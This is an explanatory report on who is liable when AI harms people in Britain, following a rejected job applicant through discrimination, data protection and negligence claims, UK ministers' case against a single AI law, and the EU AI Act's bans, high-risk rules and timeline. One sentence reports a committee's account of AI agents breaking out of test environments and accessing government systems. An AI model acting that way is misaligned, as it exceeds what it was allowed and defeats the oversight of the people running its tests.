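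A person who brings a discrimination claim over an employer's software does not have to explain how the software works. In Essop v Home Office (2017), the Supreme Court considered a civil service promotion test that ethnic minority and older candidates were much more likely to fail, for reasons nobody knew. The court held that the candidates did not have to prove the reason, because the difference in results could itself show the disadvantage. This is probably the most helpful decided case for someone challenging an opaque AI system. An employer that can't explain its software may also find it hard to justify using it.

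The candidates in Essop had the pass rates, but the applicant doesn't have the supermarket's, so her claim is most likely to fail for lack of evidence before anyone has examined the software. In Royal Mail v Efobi (2021), a postman claimed race discrimination after Royal Mail rejected his applications for more than 30 jobs. The Supreme Court held that he first had to prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, and that the tribunal did not have to hold it against Royal Mail that it had not called the people who rejected him as witnesses. A tribunal could order the supermarket to disclose its figures once the applicant's case was under way, but she has only a few months to bring a claim, and a reply to her data request may take a month.

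A data protection claim would be easier in one respect, because she would need to show only that the supermarket never told her about an automated decision, not that the decision was biased. But compensation depends on damage, and the supermarket would argue that she would not have got the job even with every notice and review the law requires. With 3,000 people applying for a few dozen jobs, this would often be true. She might recover something for distress, though probably too little to justify the cost of a lawyer.

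A claim against the software firm would be harder. The firm was not going to employ her, so the main duty under the Equality Act does not fall on it. She could argue that it acted as the supermarket's agent or knowingly helped it to discriminate, both of which the Act covers, but proving knowledge would be difficult if the firm had never tested for bias. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue the software company Workday as an agent of the employers that used its tools. No British court appears to have decided the point. It is also unsettled in America, where *AI at Work* (Das Acevedo, 2026) reviews an article by Elizabeth Tippett on how the makers of personnel software have escaped liability.

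She could also sue the firm for negligence. She would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a foreseeable loss. Her loss is purely financial, and English courts rarely award compensation for this unless the two sides had a special relationship. In Kapfunde v Abbey National (1998), a doctor assessed a job applicant's medical questionnaire for the bank, which then rejected the applicant. The Court of Appeal held that the doctor owed the applicant no duty of care. A software firm that assesses CVs for a supermarket is in a similar position and has even less contact with the applicant.

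The company that trained the foundation model is the least likely to be liable. It would argue that it could not have foreseen this particular use among thousands, and probably also that the software firm changed how the model behaved. Product liability law would not help her either. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 can make producers liable without proof of negligence, but it covers only death, injury and damage to private property, and generally applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, announced a review of how product liability law treats pure software.

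Of the three companies, she has a realistic discrimination claim only against the supermarket. Something similar happened to Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who lost access to the Uber Eats app after problems with its facial recognition checks. With funding from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and his union, he brought a tribunal claim under existing discrimination law against Uber Eats rather than Microsoft, which had supplied the underlying technology. Uber Eats paid him a settlement in 2024, but the settlement left no ruling for other workers to rely on.

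### How developers pass liability on

A contract between the supermarket and the software firm can determine how they divide the cost of a claim, but it cannot remove the applicant's right to sue the supermarket. If a tribunal awards her £15,000 and the contract limits the firm's liability to one year's fees of £6,000, the supermarket will have to pay the other £9,000 itself, even if it proves that the firm was at fault. If the firm accepted terms from the model company that exclude such claims, it cannot recover any of its £6,000 from that company, even if the model caused the problem.

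A court can disregard an unreasonable exclusion in a company's standard terms, but only if someone pays to litigate. A large supermarket might also be able to negotiate better terms before signing, but a council, a school or a ten-person firm probably can't.

*AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman's account of how English law treats AI supply chains, calls the businesses between model developers and customers the "squeezed middle". They may have to accept liability to their customers without being able to recover their losses from their suppliers. In the paper's example, an NHS trust that buys a faulty diagnostic tool could be liable to an injured patient even if it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

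Making the hospital pay first can be fair. The patient knows the hospital and not the software company, so her claim is simpler, and the hospital chose the tool. The arrangement works badly when the developer was at fault but the hospital cannot recover the money from it, because the developer then has less reason to fix the problem.

Insurance may not fill the gap. Hooper told the committee in December 2025 that American insurers were asking their regulators for permission to exclude many AI liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. A developer's promise to cover its customers' losses is worth little if the developer has neither insurance nor enough money. She warned that taxpayers may end up paying if the customer is a public body.

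### When many people have the same claim

If the ranking software is biased, it may have put hundreds of women at the same disadvantage. Each would need to discover what happened and bring a claim, alone or with others. A tribunal can compensate those who do, and can recommend steps to reduce the effect on them. Since 2015 it has not been able to make recommendations to benefit the employer's wider workforce, and it cannot make the software firm fix a product that the firm also sells to other employers.

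Data protection claims have a similar limitation. In Lloyd v Google (2021), Richard Lloyd sought compensation on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because compensation under the law then in force required proof of damage to each individual. The case concerned an older statute, but it is a serious obstacle to a single action seeking a small sum for every rejected applicant. A company can therefore cause a large total loss but face few claims if each person's loss is too small to be worth pursuing.

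The usual way to challenge a public body's policies is judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the body acted lawfully. Lefley said there had been only one such case on police facial recognition by December 2025, and attributed this to the cost and difficulty of bringing one. Central government departments are supposed to publish records of the algorithms they use, but Hooper said many uses were missing. She wanted Parliament to write the requirement into law.

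### Whether the courts can adapt

Many lawyers think that English law can cope with most of this. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement, drafted by barristers, on who is liable when AI causes unintended harm. It concluded that judges could extend existing principles case by case, as they had for earlier technologies. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that victims have remedies even without a special AI liability law.

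English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's mistake, which can be impossible to answer if nobody kept records of what an AI system did. The taskforce expects judges to draw inferences against a company whose poor records caused the uncertainty. There is also precedent for relaxing the test. In Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002), workers with a cancer caused by asbestos couldn't prove which of several employers had exposed them to the fatal fibres. The House of Lords allowed their claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. So far the courts have kept this exception to personal injury, and they would have to extend it to cover someone who lost a job opportunity.

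Courts could also extend duties to developers. The taskforce thinks the maker of a specialised tool, such as software for reading medical scans, may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that the tool made dangerous errors doctors would struggle to notice. It thinks a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses of its model. A developer that creates a "source of danger" might be liable for misuse by others, though only rarely. In Begum v Maran (2021), the Court of Appeal accepted that such a claim was arguable against a shipbroker that sold a vessel likely to end up in a dangerous Bangladeshi scrapyard. This was a preliminary ruling, and the court did not find the company liable.

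The taskforce compares the developer of a general AI model to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit crimes but is not usually responsible for them. Lefley drew the opposite lesson from knives in her evidence. Parliament has banned the manufacture of some knives, restricted who can buy others, and made it an offence to carry one in public without a good reason. I find her argument more persuasive about what the law should be, because it shows that several people can be responsible at once. The taskforce was describing the current law, probably correctly.

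The statement also doesn't bind judges, and it leaves out data protection and public authorities' use of AI, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Those subjects include prisoner profiling, police facial recognition and the rules on automated decisions, so the taskforce's conclusions offer more reassurance to a business with a faulty AI system and a written contract than to a prisoner.

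The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted data protection law in a way that could cover developers. In the SCHUFA case (2023), it held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, the software firm that ranked the supermarket's applicants could itself owe them safeguards. British courts can take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

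The courts' record with computer evidence is a reason for caution. They convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of crimes such as theft and false accounting in cases where the Post Office relied on data from Horizon, its faulty accounting system. Lefley told the committee the scandal had shown that the criminal justice system was badly equipped to let the least powerful people scrutinise such evidence. Judges had the legal power to question the data, but defendants could not get the information they needed to show it was wrong.

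Adapting the law through litigation is also slow. South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017, and the Court of Appeal did not rule against the force until August 2020. Parliament isn't always faster, and a detailed statute can be out of date by the time it takes effect. But judges can rule only on the cases people bring, and the applicant with the career break is unlikely to bring one while she believes a manager read her CV.

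## The case for relying on existing laws and regulators

Ministers accept that AI can harm people, but they don't think Britain needs a single AI law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made their case at greatest length on 25 February 2026, in evidence that appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that existing laws apply to AI, that regulators should enforce them in the sectors they know, and that Parliament should add rules when those laws turn out not to cover a specific harm.

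### Regulating harms instead of a technology

Narayan thinks the law should treat AI no differently from linear regression, a much older statistical method that predicts a result by fitting a line to past data. His department had told the committee in writing that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", and he confirmed that this included government departments.

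A good argument for relying on existing laws is that a law on AI has to define AI, and several of the systems that worried the committee would be borderline under any likely definition. The tool that estimates violence in prisons, for example, is a fairly simple statistical model. Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative member, asked Narayan about an algorithm for detecting benefit fraud that had produced discriminatory results. Narayan couldn't remember whether it was an AI model or "just a linear regression model". The distinction would not matter to a claimant who was wrongly flagged, and the Equality Act covers both. If Parliament placed heavy duties on AI alone, a council could avoid them by going back to a cruder formula that was just as unfair.

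The argument for sector regulators is that the same model can do different kinds of damage in different places. A language model might leave out an allergy when summarising a patient's notes in a hospital, or mark down everyone with a career break when ranking job applicants for a supermarket. A medical regulator already knows how hospitals keep records and which errors kill people, while a new AI regulator would have to learn this or ask. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, repeated in December that Britain relies on oversight by sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

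Ministers can also point to gaps they have filled. The Online Safety Act covered services on which users talk to each other and services that search the web, but a chatbot that did neither could fall outside it. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring such chatbots under the Act. It had also made developers, not only users, criminally liable over models that can create child sexual abuse material. In a speech that October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) also cited the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Sexualised deepfakes were one of the four uses of AI in the committee's summary, so the government can fairly claim to have acted there without a general AI law.

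Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member, pressed Narayan on the lack of a prior approval process for AI like the one for medicines. He replied that AI was much more like the internet than a medicine. Regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models before release and works with their developers to reduce risks. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

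The institute's testing is a strength, but it does little to protect the rights the committee was investigating. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its scientists look for dangers such as AI helping people carry out cyber-attacks. They do not check whether recruitment software ranks women fairly, and the firm that makes the supermarket's software would probably never deal with them.

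### What the minister could not answer

Filling regulatory gaps one at a time depends on someone looking for them. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who sat in on the session, said that a Commons committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had since promised legislation to address any gaps. Narayan said he had not seen a single analysis of this kind. His one worked example of finding and closing a gap was online safety. He agreed that he was confident about the areas his department covered but not about the others.

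Several of his other answers were similar. He said another minister was responsible for public services' use of AI. He didn't know what powers the Government Digital Service had to enforce the technical standards it sets for departments, and he offered to write to the committee about how the safeguards on automated decisions are monitored. These were reasonable questions for the minister for AI, and his answers support the committee's complaint that nobody has an overall view. Still, a junior minister can't know everything, and Lord Alton praised his grasp of the subject at the end.

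He was least convincing on regulators' power to stop a system before release. When asked which regulators could do this, he cited the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act sets for automated decisions. Organisations must meet those conditions, but the conditions do not require them to show a regulator anything before they switch a system on.

Narayan listed the courts, employment law, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom's complaints system for online safety as routes to redress. Lord Murray asked whether these could cope with harm on the scale that AI makes possible. Narayan said this worried him too, because offenders might automate faster than the regulators pursuing them. He mentioned a new fund to improve regulators' AI skills. Lord Murray also observed that the government had learned about the discriminatory benefits algorithm through campaigners' efforts.

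That last example shows a bias in the harm-by-harm approach. A sexualised deepfake is visible and its victim knows that someone has wronged her, so ministers hear about it and change the law. The applicant whom the supermarket's software ranked 2,000th does not know what happened, so she will not write to her MP. Waiting for people to report harm therefore works worst for the hidden decisions that most concerned the committee.

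### What the companies asked for

Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports evidence from two technology executives who appeared on the same afternoon as Narayan. Ginny Badanes, Microsoft's general manager of tech for society, said the problem was fragmentation rather than a lack of activity. Companies develop, test and deploy advanced AI across many borders, and she worried that differing national approaches would fail to address the underlying risks to safety and human rights. Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, said his company doesn't build separate models for different countries.

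Common standards would also help developers and small countries. If thirty countries each required a slightly different test for bias, a developer would have to run thirty tests on the same model, taking staff away from fixing the problems the first test found. A good shared test would let a small country benefit from work it could not afford to do itself. But somebody has to agree the standard and make companies follow it. Sherman stopped short of calling for binding global treaties, and without some binding law a company can ignore a standard it dislikes.

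Both executives wanted rules to vary with risk, which is close to the committee's position. Badanes, for example, considered a tutoring app less risky than a chatbot with which a child can form a relationship.

The executives were less specific about who should pay when something goes wrong. Badanes said accountability should lie "where there's meaningful control", which might mean with the maker of the model, the organisation using it or a malicious user. Sherman expected courts to look at "multiple players". Badanes's principle is sensible, and in the supermarket example it would often support the committee's position, because the supermarket can end up paying for faults in a foundation model that it does not control. The committee wants Parliament to turn something like this principle into legal duties, whereas the executives proposed no legal framework.

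Sherman called the British strategy "a really thoughtful and sensible approach" and in some respects a global model, and Badanes called it "a sensible start". Praise from companies for a system that places few duties on them is weak evidence that it protects anyone else. The companies' evidence about how they build and sell AI is more useful, because they know more about that than the committee does.

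### Whether a broad law would slow growth

The economic objection to a broad AI law is mostly about fixed costs. If approval for a high-risk product required £150,000 of testing and paperwork, a company with annual sales of £1 billion would spend 0.015% of those sales on approval. The small firm that makes the ranking software, with annual sales of £1.5 million, would spend a tenth and might wait months before it could sell anything. Some firms like it would never start. The law could then protect large technology companies from competition, even though the committee intends it as a check on them.

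Delay also harms the public. If a hospital gets a useful diagnostic tool a year late, some patients will miss a diagnosis it would have provided. They won't know this, so they will go unnoticed, like the rejected job applicant, and a regulator who fears blame for approving a bad product has little reason to consider them.

Some of the best evidence that rules can have this effect comes from data protection. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the EU's data protection law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. These counts give a trivial game as much weight as a banking app and leave out any gains in privacy. The law also applied to almost every app that handled personal data, while the committee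 wants its heaviest duties only for high-risk systems. The study shows that broad rules can drive small developers out of a market, but it doesn't show how many the committee's bill would affect.

The government's own plan for reducing these costs is the AI Growth Lab, in which companies would test products with some regulations relaxed. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had consulted on red lines for the lab, and that he was thinking mainly of human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property. In February the government had not finished designing the lab, so he could not say how the products would be tested for risks to rights.

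The Joint Committee on Human Rights does not think Britain has to choose between growth and rights. Its summary accepts that AI can create economic growth and credits the government with "important steps" to reduce some risks, especially to national security. In a question to Narayan, Lord Alton suggested that strong guardrails prevent harm and so promote public trust, without which the country will not get AI's full benefits. Narayan largely agreed, saying that people too often see innovation and safety as a trade-off and that he was more interested in where they overlap.

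Others have since made the same case. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it. It said recent incidents had damaged that trust, including some in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. Badanes also told the human rights committee that people won't use technology they don't trust.

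This argument is stronger for some products than for others. A patient who distrusts a health app can delete it, so the app's developer has a commercial reason to welcome rules that reassure her. But the job applicant cannot refuse to let the supermarket rank her, and her distrust doesn't reduce sales for the firm that sells the ranking system, because its customer is the supermarket. A law to protect her might well cost that firm money without bringing it more buyers. The case for protecting her has to be that she has a right not to suffer discrimination, whether or not protecting her helps the economy.

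The objectors have no estimate of what a British law of this design would cost, and the committee has no estimate of how much it would increase the use of AI. The strongest objection to the committee's position is the burden on small firms, which Parliament could reduce by providing free tests or standard paperwork. The lighter duties the committee prefers for low-risk systems would help most small firms, but not those that make recruitment software.

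### The bill the government promised in 2024

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech on 17 July, which set out its planned laws, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers (quoted by Rijo from the committee's report). That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. By June 2025 ministers had put this off in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. No AI bill had appeared when the committee reported in September 2026.

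The committee presents its bill as something ministers have already promised, which is only partly fair. Ministers broke their 2024 commitment, but it was narrower than the committee's bill and covered only the most powerful models. A bill that met that commitment might have required the company behind the foundation model to let the government test for dangerous capabilities. It would not have needed to cover ranking job applicants or telling people when software makes a decision about them.

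Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was still keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

He sounded less open at the Labour Party conference that month. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reports that he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). He argued that copyright law made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models in Britain, and that the country lacked the energy and data centres anyway.

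Lawyers quickly disputed the legal half of this claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has a licence to use. One that copies other people's work without permission risks an expensive civil claim from the owners, but that is not a ban on training. Britain's data centre capacity is also growing, and the government expects it to at least double between 2024 and 2030. In any case, a rule about where companies train models would not affect those trained in America and sold in Britain.

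On 12 October Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London and made a written statement to Parliament. In the speech, he said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He compared the present to the Industrial Revolution, when early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors at first. He concluded that institutions with expertise matter as much as laws.

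The history supports him on enforcement and shows why an AI Act alone might not be enough. But Parliament created the inspectorate through the Factory Act of 1833, which also gave inspectors the right to enter mills. The AI Security Institute has access to a model only if the developer agrees. Narayan had told the committee in February that he saw no reason to put the institute on a statutory footing, since no similar body in the world had better access.

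In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that by October the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and American officials "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He also announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and an extension of a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws in government software. None of the measures concerned discrimination or the right to challenge a decision, and he did not announce an AI bill.

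On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as much more sweeping, giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Much will depend on the secondary legislation due to follow. Even on Smith's reading, the powers belong to a bill about cyber security, so they would not help someone rejected for a job by an algorithm.

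### Whether Britain could lose access to AI models

Reynolds made the government's most forceful argument against a new law when he appeared on the BBC on 6 December. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed legally requiring independent tests before companies release their most advanced models. He feared that if Britain passed a law, it would lose access to these models, most of which come from the United States. He said that having rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

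According to Constantin, officials also feared that a new regulator might make American companies less willing to give the AI Security Institute early access to their models. That would be a serious loss, because the government should learn what these models can do before criminals do. The institute recently found, for example, that two OpenAI systems could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours.

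Companies sometimes keep products out of a market because of its rules. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model for handling both images and text in the European Union, citing the regulatory environment there. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would give up less by leaving it. But companies also adapt to rules. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the data protection authority objected to how it used personal data, and restored it about four weeks later with better privacy information and a check on users' ages. Byrne was more confident in reply to Reynolds, saying that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

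How much regulation a company would tolerate probably depends on what the law required. A test that delayed every new model by six months might well persuade an American developer to launch elsewhere first. A duty to tell customers about known biases would be much cheaper to meet. The government's own amendment suggests that ministers see this difference, since according to Smith they want powers over foreign AI companies, and they presumably do not expect those companies to leave.

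Reynolds's argument also applies to only part of what the committee wants. Prison managers use tools that the state controls, so no foreign company can withdraw them in protest. A supermarket could tell applicants that it uses ranking software without any action from an American laboratory. The argument is stronger when the duties fall on the developer of the foundation model. That developer might respond to heavy British rules on recruitment by forbidding customers to use the model for recruitment in Britain, and the small software firm would then need another supplier.

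Ministers would prefer an international agreement. Burnham plans to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office. An agreement would reduce the danger of one country losing access on its own. But a government could fully honour that principle while its police used biased facial recognition under human supervision.

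### The missing reply and the campaigners' letter

The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. Three days later, ten campaigners and experts wrote to Burnham to complain that none had come. Open Rights Group published their letter on 1 December, and the government had still not published a reply when Reynolds gave his interview.

The signatories asked for an AI bill that would do at least five things:

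- place mandatory duties on organisations across the AI lifecycle
- prohibit AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights
- create an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold organisations to account
- ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI
- contain no exceptions that would weaken the protection of rights

The first four largely follow the committee's recommendations. Any government would find the fifth the hardest to accept, because ministers nearly always want exceptions for national security, and the treaty allows them. The letter does not say which exceptions would be tolerable.

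Several signatories, including Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch and tèmítópé lasade-anderson of Glitch, had given evidence to the inquiry. Their support shows that the committee's plan satisfied many of the people who had asked for something like it, but it is not an independent check on the plan. No developer or employer signed.

They also suggested that the government's silence might be a sign that it systematically overlooks AI's effects on human rights. A late reply is poor evidence for this, since departments often miss the deadline. The October statement is better evidence, because Narayan already had the committee's report and chose measures almost entirely about security. Reynolds has since rejected compulsory testing of the most advanced models, but ministers have yet to say whether people should have a right to know when AI helps make a decision about them. Such a right would not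 put access to any model at risk.

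## Whether the EU AI Act is fit for purpose

The EU AI Act is probably the best candidate for a counterexample to Alex Sobel's claim that no country has adequate rules for AI. The European Union adopted it in 2024, it applies in 27 countries, and it covers most of the practices that worried his committee. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski, 2026) calls it the world's first omnibus AI regulation, meaning a single law for AI across the whole economy.

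The committee's "useful point of departure" remark was a limited endorsement, since it concerned only the due diligence that companies should carry out. Rijo reports that the committee wanted provisions tailored to the UK. The contents list of the committee's report shows about a page on due diligence and no heading for the Act, so checking Sobel's verdict on Europe requires looking at the Act itself.

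Some of the evidence to the committee was more favourable to the Act. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* used the Act as a benchmark for Britain. It also proposed a "reverse burden of proof", which the Act does not contain, to help victims of algorithmic discrimination.

### What the Act bans

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine practices that Article 5 prohibits. They include harmful manipulation, social scoring, scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school.

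Some of the Act's bans are narrower than they sound. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits software that uses only a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Software used to choose which district police patrol makes no prediction about a named person, so the ban generally doesn't cover it, even if the software was trained on biased crime records.

The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except to find specific people in three situations: when looking for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, when responding to an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and when searching for suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must pass its own law to use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. This is much stricter than the British position, but police can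 still scan everyone who walks past while they look for one person.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and added its newest ban. Since 2 December 2026, companies have been barred from supplying an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not put reasonable safeguards in place. It therefore applies to the developers of "nudification" apps, whose part in the harm the committee had noted. Article 2(10) excludes purely personal use, so prosecutors would have to use national criminal law to charge a man who used such an app on a photograph of his neighbour.

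### How high-risk systems get onto the market

Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that already need checks, such as medical devices and lifts. Others appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes education, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and employment. Point 4 of the annex covers software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or monitors workers' performance.

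The annex also covers tools that law enforcement bodies use to assess someone's risk of offending, and the Act's definition of those bodies includes prison services, so the British tool that estimates violence in prisons would probably be high-risk if an EU country used it. But the Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI in Article 3(1), and a fairly simple statistical model might not qualify.

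Before selling a high-risk system, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It has to:

- assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination
- make the system keep logs
- design it so that a person can oversee it
- write technical documents and instructions for customers

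The data must also suit the place where customers will use the system. A firm that had tested its ranking software only on CVs from British schools would have trouble showing that its data suited a customer in Portugal.

As Kaminski explains, the core of the Act follows Europe's product safety regime. A toy manufacturer, for example, checks its toy against official requirements, signs a declaration that it complies, and puts a CE mark on the box. Article 43(2) lets AI developers do the same, without any outside check, for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment. Only the annex's biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need assessment by an independent organisation (a "notified body"), and their developers can often avoid this by following official technical standards.

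These are called harmonised standards. If a developer follows one, the law presumes that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for producing the standards on high-risk AI. Only one, on AI companies' quality management systems, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament's research service updated that month.

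A developer can also decide that its product is not high-risk despite falling within Annex III. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. Software that just converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The ranking software would not, because systems that profile people are always high-risk.

### What deployers have to do

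Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to follow the instructions for use, give trained staff the authority to oversee it, monitor how it performs, and usually keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using one in the workplace. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

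Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They must describe who could be harmed and how, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the authorities of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A council that used the ranking software would have to do an assessment but a supermarket would not, even though a rejected applicant could suffer the same harm in both cases.

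### Foundation models and transparency

Article 53 requires developers of foundation models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models", to document them and explain their capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights. However, Article 51 presumes it only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, although a smaller model could be just as biased against women.

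The Digital Omnibus helped small firms that build on other companies' models. Under the new Article 25(4), a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give, and the authorities can fine it if it does not. The firm that makes the ranking software could use this to learn about weaknesses in the foundation model. This partly addresses the committee's complaint that large technology companies pass liability down the chain, though it gives the firm information rather than money.

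However, Article 25(2) contains an exception for finished AI systems, such as a general chatbot. A developer that clearly states that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one does not have to help a firm that does so anyway. A large company could easily put such a sentence in its standard terms.

Article 50 sets separate transparency duties that apply whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties do not help a job applicant who is ranked by software, because she does not interact with the software.

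### Who enforces the Act

National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act. They can demand documents and training data, and order a company to correct a system or withdraw it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems built on a developer's own model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. AI Office officials can inspect company premises. The Office would supervise recruitment software that a large technology company built on its own model, but a national authority would supervise the ranking software because a small firm made it by adapting another company's model.

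Under Article 99, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaking most of the rules on high-risk systems. For large companies the limit is whichever amount is higher, and for small companies whichever is lower. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for failing to tell applicants about the software, while a software firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000. The 3% fine does not cover breaches of Article 27, so national law determines the usual penalty for skipping a rights assessment.

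Governments were slow to set up this system. Many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, according to Hanane Taidi, who runs a trade association for testing and certification companies. She told Euronews (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025) that the system "cannot fully function" until those authorities exist, because nobody can approve the notified bodies. Her members earn money from such assessments, but the European Union also cited delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

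### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them by 16 months. It did not change the start dates of many other duties, including the transparency rules, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
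| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, the right to complain, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems for making sexual images without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
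| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row results from Article 111(2), which may matter more than the delay. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that this exemption covers further copies of the same type and model, not only those already sold. If the ranking firm releases its product in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the firm can still sell it to new supermarkets in 2029 without meeting any of the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends in 2030 for the public sector but has no end date for private companies.

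AI products change often, so many will lose their exemption from the high-risk rules. But the exemption gives developers a reason to avoid major fixes. A firm that found its software was marking women down might hesitate to rebuild it if doing so would subject the product to all the high-risk rules.

### What the Act would do for the rejected applicant

Suppose the woman with the four-year career break applies to a supermarket in Dublin in 2028, and the supermarket ranks applicants with software launched that year. The developer should have checked the software for bias against women before selling it. The supermarket would have to tell her that it uses the software, so she would already know more than an applicant in Britain who is told nothing because a manager made the final choice.

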